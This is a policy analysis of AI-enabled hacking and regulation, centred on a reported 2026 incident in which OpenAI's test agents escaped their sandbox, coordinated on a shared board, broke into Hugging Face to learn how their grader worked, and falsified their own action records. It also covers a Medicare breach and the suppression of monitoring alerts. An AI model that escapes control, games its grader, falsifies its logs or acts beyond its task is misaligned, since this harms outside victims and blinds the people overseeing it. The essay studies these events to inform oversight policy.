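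Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to powerful models so that they can secure important software. By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, an online article about an update from Anthropic. OpenAI has a cybersecurity grant programme. Narayanan and Kapoor call these efforts important but insufficient.

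The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety. After a model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix and test it, and then every user has to install it. The article's main argument is that repairs have fallen behind discoveries. Ten thousand reports could slow repairs if a small team of volunteers has to sort the serious ones from the trivial.

### The danger between a fix and its installation

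Publishing a security fix creates a danger, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic tested how quickly its Mythos model could do this. Given 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, Mythos turned 8 into working attacks. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built 8 attacks that gave full control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of these took about 5.7 hours.

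Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but open-weight models can now do similar work. Firefox's developers publish code changes before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned such changes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, an amount even a small criminal group could afford.

Real attackers are also moving quickly. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it became public, and a flaw in a product called Marimo less than 10 hours after disclosure. The article does not establish that these attackers used AI.

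Suppose a hospital updates its computers once a month, and a software company publishes a fix the day after the latest update. The hospital stays vulnerable for about 30 days. If attackers need three weeks to turn the fix into an attack, they have about 9 days to use it. If a model does the work in six hours, they have almost the whole month. Weekly updates would have removed the danger when attackers needed three weeks, but now they would still leave attackers nearly a week.

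Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to install software updates. An update can crash a system, so staff need to test it first, and many updates require them to switch equipment off. A large technology company can run spare machines during the work, but a small hospital may have none, and no full-time security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor say schools, power grids and small government agencies are similarly exposed.

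A programme that repairs thousands of software flaws can make hospitals less safe for a time. The fixes protect organisations that install them quickly, but also give attackers clues to use against those that do not. More money for finding flaws will not solve this unless slower organisations also get help installing fixes.

Disclosure rules may have to change as well. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish it. Security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this practice no longer makes sense, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. One of its assumptions is that nobody else has found the flaw, which is much less likely when many people can run the same models.

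AI could eventually do some of the repairs itself. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes organisations using AI agents to find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. This would help most where makers respond slowly. But a hospital that let an agent rewrite the software on its medical equipment would need a way to check that the new version still worked.

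### Whether defenders can move fast enough

Resilience needs many organisations to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is one reason it seems unappealing. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to change how they work, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single letter. Narayanan and Kapoor call the federal government's record on resilience underwhelming and conclude that the government needs to get better at ordinary policymaking.

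Gene synthesis screening shows how slowly such defences can be put in place. The new policy will take full effect about 26 months after the August 2025 deadline in Trump's order. In that time, open-weight models could catch up with the closed frontier several times over. Screening was also an easy case, because both parties, the AI companies and much of the industry that had to comply supported it.

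Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about jobs because they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption makes the problem of defence worse. Hospitals that are slow to use AI for diagnosis will probably be slow to use it for security too. Attackers don't need a committee's approval, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they can skip the slow adoption process.

Optimists can reply that a few large companies fix many of the flaws. When Microsoft or Google fixes a widely used program and installs the fix automatically, millions of customers benefit without deciding anything. Automatic fixes are common for phones and browsers, but much less so for hospital equipment and power stations.

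Resilience leaves a hospital to pay for protection against abilities that someone else sells. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but Ball's objection to leaving the police and taxpayers to deal with mass AI fraud applies here too. A levy on frontier developers could pay for security staff at small hospitals without restricting any model, although it would raise little from the foreign companies that release the leading open-weight models.

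Defenders have even fewer options against some threats. Suppliers can screen DNA orders and developers can patch software, but nobody can do the same for a person whom an AI system is trying to manipulate through ordinary conversation. Banks can help prevent fraud by delaying suspicious payments, but there is no similar step at which to stop a campaign that aims only to change what people believe.

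### Thompson's case for restrictions

In May 2026, Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of the "normal technology" thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He praised the original essay and agreed that growth and employment figures fitted the thesis so far. He also thought it normal for a new technology to go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as coal mining and meatpacking did. But he asked what would happen if the thesis were wrong and AI systems began to build better versions of themselves.

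He argues for restrictions on the grounds that new general-purpose technologies bring risks that past experience does not reveal. AI is especially hard to predict because it can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he does not explain where the restrictions would end. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would eventually have to control open-weight models and ordinary paid access to strong models. It might also want to approve each release or limit where researchers can work. The same problem will recur with new technologies, so they fear a permanent expansion of the state's power over what people may build and publish.

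They support this with the history of encryption. The US government once feared that encryption would let criminals escape surveillance, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself secret access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

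The history is less helpful on Thompson's main point, which is a worry about abilities that nobody has identified yet. Officials in the 1990s understood what encryption did and disagreed about whether its benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Gene synthesis screening works because biologists know which sequences to look for, and a software fix works because someone has found the flaw. General measures like early warning systems and better-prepared hospitals would help with surprises, but less reliably.

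The two sides are closer on temporary restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access might help in the short run. They usually contrast restricting access with strengthening defences, but Project Glasswing did both. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, which gave its partners the time they needed to repair software with the model.

The government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June was much less useful, because it cut off defenders too. A restriction meant to give defenders more time should let them keep their access.

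Any delay in publicly releasing a powerful hacking model should also end on a fixed date. If open-weight models are about six months behind the leading closed models, a government could delay release for up to three months while hospitals, utilities and software companies got early access and help fixing flaws. By the end of a much longer delay, attackers could probably download a similar model, and the delay would mainly hold back honest customers.

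## How the measures deal with loss of control

Many of the measures that optimist policy writers accept deal with people who misuse a model or companies that release an unsafe one. Neither happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

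### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the attack. OpenAI gives most of the dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training got online without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this, and also saw an agent exchanging messages with others |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test need not stop |
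| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, and shut the system down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests got online |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and began containing it |
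| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports |

The people who saw the early signs did not connect them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. It accepts that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI did not notice until 11 days after the agents got online, six days after the intrusion had ended. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The agents had already downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of servers. Hugging Face said the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests.

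Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own staff noticed suspicious activity and then contacted Hugging Face.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could redact non-public information from their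 report. They say it removed nothing important without a note in the text.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the software that graded them worked. OpenAI had said at first that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. But OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and those agents started looking for a way to trick the grading software. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

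The investigation found that the agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning acknowledged that it was outside their task and unethical. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier report, in July, that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample also showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the grading software, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about motive, but people rely on the same records when they investigate an incident.

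### The Medicare portal

A smaller case shows how long a victim can go without hearing about a breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

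Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

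California's SB 53 would not have shortened the delay. Reading unpublished spending figures falls far short of a critical safety incident, and even for critical safety incidents the act requires developers to notify the state, not the victim. A duty to warn victims would place very little burden on developers, and it would help victims whether or not the breach was evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

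### Each measure against the facts

DNA screening has no bearing on a software attack. The other measures fared as follows:

| Measure | Did it apply to the Hugging Face attack? | What it did or might have done |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reports | No, according to state officials | Nothing |
| SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use | Possibly, if OpenAI had assessed this risk | Unknown, because the summaries are confidential |
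| Use-based rules | Poorly, because no customer or criminal was involved | General law let California sue afterwards |
| A shield against misuse claims, as Ball proposed | No such law existed, and Ball's version would not have covered the attack | Hugging Face could still have sued for negligence |
| Outside audits | SB 53 requires none | An auditor with access to the right records could have found the agents' messages |
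| Whistleblower protection | Probably only for some staff | Staff saw warning signs from May onwards |
| Pre-release tests under the June executive order | No, since the main model was not meant for release | Nothing |
| Defences outside the developer | Yes | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but Australia missed the Medicare breach |

SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running only from the act's category for deception, although KQED reported that the act expressly excludes such tests. A spokesperson for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

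The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule might have done better. If "loss of control" covers agents in training that get online without permission, OpenAI would have had to report to the government at the end of May, about six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that such a minor event did not count.

Use-based rules punish wrongdoers, but no person chose to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would probably count as a crime and lead to an indictment or sanctions. Prosecuting a company is harder when its staff did not know what their agents were doing. But California's lawsuit relies on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community). This supports Thierer's claim that existing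 law covers many AI harms, at least after they have occurred.

The June order also had no effect on what OpenAI's own agents could do, because it restricted only customers. Officials had limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because they worried about its hacking ability. On 8 July, the day before the public got access, agents in OpenAI's own tests got online. Over the next few days, agents running on a version of GPT-5.6 without its usual safeguards took part in the attack.

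An employee could have warned the state, but the law might not have protected her. In May she would have seen agents trading messages about unfinished tasks, which is hardly reasonable cause to fear 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She could also have reported OpenAI if it was breaking its published framework. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but these may not have been part of the framework.

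An auditor's chance of finding a problem by sampling records would have depended on how common the problem was. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. If there were 30,000, and 1,200 used the message board, a random sample of 100 agents' records would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The Medicare breach involved one agent among billions of runs, so a sample of any practical size would almost certainly have missed it. Searching all the records is very expensive. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review its old records. A whole basic audit costs about as much as one day of that review.

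An audit every six months could have caught the agents' messages in June, but it would have fallen between the first signs and the attack only by luck. Continuous monitoring has a better chance of catching the signs in time, and only the company can easily do it. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had left those safeguards out of the tests, partly to measure its models' full capabilities.

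Outside defences worked best, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience. Hugging Face stopped the attack without needing a warning from OpenAI or the government. But it is a technology company with its own security engineers. The Australian agency was less well prepared, and hospitals and schools would often be even less prepared.

### What regulators did

OpenAI had told Bloomberg that it was in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. But SB 53 did not require a report, so the state's formal role began with investigations after the news was public. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and the attorneys general of 15 states led by Iowa asked it for information. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several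 AI companies.

Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by then, and notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The allegations are unproven.

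CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had got into three outside organisations during tests, and Meta has reported incidents of its own. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence did not show that they had nothing to report.

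Bonta's investigation suggests that subpoenas are a poor substitute for a reporting duty. He complains that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. Either way, the state was still asking in November for a full list of incidents, including some from the spring. A law requiring a short report on each incident would have given the state most of that list much earlier.

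### Nobody outside could stop the tests

OpenAI alone decided to resume its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after shutting down a system its agents had taken over. No measure in force clearly gives anyone outside a company the power to halt training or internal use of a model.

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines. California's SB 813 lets a private verifier report a danger to the company that hired it, and the June order explicitly creates no licence. Export controls come closest to a power to stop training, since the suspension of Claude Fable 5 covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. But that power restricts foreign access to technology, and using it to stop American engineers from training a model on their own premises would require a very broad reading.

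Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the ones he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could become a real power to stop dangerous tests, but a lawsuit is slow compared with the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

The pauses of 2026 were therefore voluntary. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had got out of its test environment and posted material online. But KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to halt development if their models approached certain dangers. SB 53 would make such a promise binding if a company included it in its framework, but the company could remove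 it by publishing the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Even a company that wants to stop an AI system may be slow to do so. According to the complaint, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, its monitoring detected within minutes that an agent in training had got out and was using an outside chatbot. Nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened.

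The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap by letting the commerce secretary suspend development or internal use when a catastrophic risk is imminent. But the bill has not passed, and the events of early July might not have met that condition. Newsom has asked for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A switch would have helped little between 8 and 19 July, because OpenAI did not know anything was wrong.

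### When the damage exceeds a company's assets

Many optimists would rely on liability where the law has no power to stop a company in advance. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, *D* the damage and *W* the company's assets, and the company always loses in court, then:

expected cost to the company = *p* × min(*D*, *W*)

where min(*D*, *W*) means the smaller of the two.

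Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 0.5% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss is $5 billion a year, but the developer's is only $500 million because it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage.

Suppose better monitoring of a developer's agents would cost $1 billion a year and halve the risk. It would save the public $2.5 billion a year, so it would be well worth buying, but it would save the developer only $250 million. A developer that considered only its legal costs would not buy it unless its assets were at least $400 billion. A startup with $200 million in assets would have even less reason to be careful, since its expected legal costs are $1 million a year.

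Liability gives a developer the right incentive when the damage is smaller than the company's assets. A developer with $100 billion, for example, faces the whole expected cost of a $20 billion disaster, which is $100 million a year. OpenAI could presumably pay for the damage at Hugging Face many times over. Liability is therefore a reasonable way to deal with incidents like those of 2026, but it works poorly for the catastrophes that worry people most.

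Real incentives can be stronger or weaker than in the formula. Managers want to protect their jobs and reputations, which makes them more careful. But victims may fail to prove their case, which lowers the expected cost. Compulsory insurance would help because it effectively adds the insurer's money to *W*, although nobody offers cover for $1 trillion.

Civil penalties can also be small. California is suing for up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to review its records. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, but the changes it could order probably matter more.

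### What Narayanan and Kapoor would answer

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers or users. By "speculative" they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk of catastrophe is above zero. An asteroid impact is unlikely but not speculative in this sense, because asteroids have hit the Earth before. Narayanan and Kapoor support research to resolve the uncertainty, but they do not want governments to restrict AI on the assumption that the danger is real.

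Optimists also doubt that companies would give a misaligned system much power, because a system has to work well where mistakes do little harm before it makes important decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

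Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models already deceive the people who test them, but treat this as an engineering problem. Developers already test for deception and can use AI to detect it. They can also examine a model's internal workings, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect. Some methods work even if a model is misaligned, such as limiting its access, monitoring it and cutting it off automatically when it behaves strangely. Other organisations' defences provide a further layer of protection.

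The attack on Hugging Face supports much of this. OpenAI responded with ordinary engineering, including stronger isolation, more monitoring and a better process for handling incidents. Some of these changes seem to have worked, since OpenAI detected the September escape in minutes. Hugging Face's own defences provided the extra layer of protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The episode gives less support to the paperclip argument. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a failed test leads to shutdown and redesign, but that depends on someone noticing the failure, understanding it, and being willing to accept the delay. OpenAI's tests were supposed to be a place where mistakes would do little harm, but the agents attacked a real company from inside them. When the agents misbehaved in June, staff let the test continue. After staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal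 system, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within two days.

Engineering may also fail to keep up. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, a research report from the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither finding shows that the problem is unsolvable, but it is more urgent if it gets harder with each new model.

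### What Ball would answer

Ball thinks an AI that wanted power would do better to trade than to fight, because war brings heavy losses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit this argument well. They were trying to pass a test, not to gain power, and they did not weigh the consequences of a conflict with a company, a government or the public. To pass the test, hundreds of them committed what would be a serious crime for a person. An AI system that pursues a small goal by any available means can still do great damage.

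His policy proposals fit the case much better, because his auditors would examine the whole company, including its use of AI to build more capable AI. An audit of released models would have missed the main model in the attack, which was an internal prototype, and the fact that some of the agents had been trained while the first message board was in use.

But Ball's auditors would mainly check whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework didn't cover monitoring agents during tests, OpenAI could have passed the audit and still missed the attack. An auditor would also need the right to question the framework itself, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for the largest developers.

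Ball started work at OpenAI on 6 July, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five days later. He made these proposals before the attack, so they are not a defence of OpenAI's conduct, but he now has an interest in how governments respond to the attack.

OpenAI asked California to add a monitoring duty to SB 53 that would cover behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for protections to stop models from getting around a developer's own security. These changes would be useful and would address the cause of the attack, but they would leave the decision to stop with the company.

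### The case for stronger powers

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right that it would have given the state more legal power to act, because it would have required reasonable care before a model's release and let the state go to court over a violation before a disaster. But the bill may not have prevented the attack. Its yearly audits would not have begun until 2026, and OpenAI could already shut its agents down, as the bill would have required, but did not know that it needed to.

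Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The worry is that more capable agents might hide better, so a later failure could do far more damage before anyone noticed. Singer and colleagues also expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious, and they want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

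The attack is good evidence that agents can work together on a large scale against their developer's intentions, and that a leading company can miss this for days. It is weaker evidence that agents will try to take power, because their goal was narrow and the activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended. OpenAI had also removed safeguards and set impossible tasks, which probably made bad behaviour more likely. But OpenAI itself describes the agents' actions as misaligned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the dispute is now mostly about how far such behaviour could go.

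The low rate of incidents is not very comforting either. If OpenAI found 80 incidents in a billion runs, the rate was one in 12.5 million, and it was lower if there were several billion runs. At one in 12.5 million, a company that ran ten billion agents would have 800 incidents. One of them could involve hundreds of agents, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. They would need deep access to find out which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a much narrower brief. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but it thinks more limited ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

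Some legislators also want the industry to slow down. In early September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois frontier laws urged AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent parties to verify it (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, and that the agreement should not replace legislation. The agreement would depend on the companies' consent, and a company that thought it was about to overtake its rivals would have little reason to sign.

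A narrow legal power to stop tests would be easier to reconcile with the optimists' views than a general licence. For example, a law could require a company to report when agents break out of a test or take over its internal systems, and bar it from resuming that kind of test until an outside investigator confirms that the company has fixed the cause. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have decided alone to restart its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack would probably not have happened when it did.

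A long hold under such a rule could delay safety work, because companies run hacking tests to learn what safeguards their models need. A company might also classify an escape as a minor fault to avoid a hold. The law could reduce these problems by giving the investigator ten days to object and by fining companies that fail to report. The rule would still do nothing about an escape that nobody notices, so the law would also have to require companies to monitor agents during tests as closely as OpenAI monitors them in its public products.
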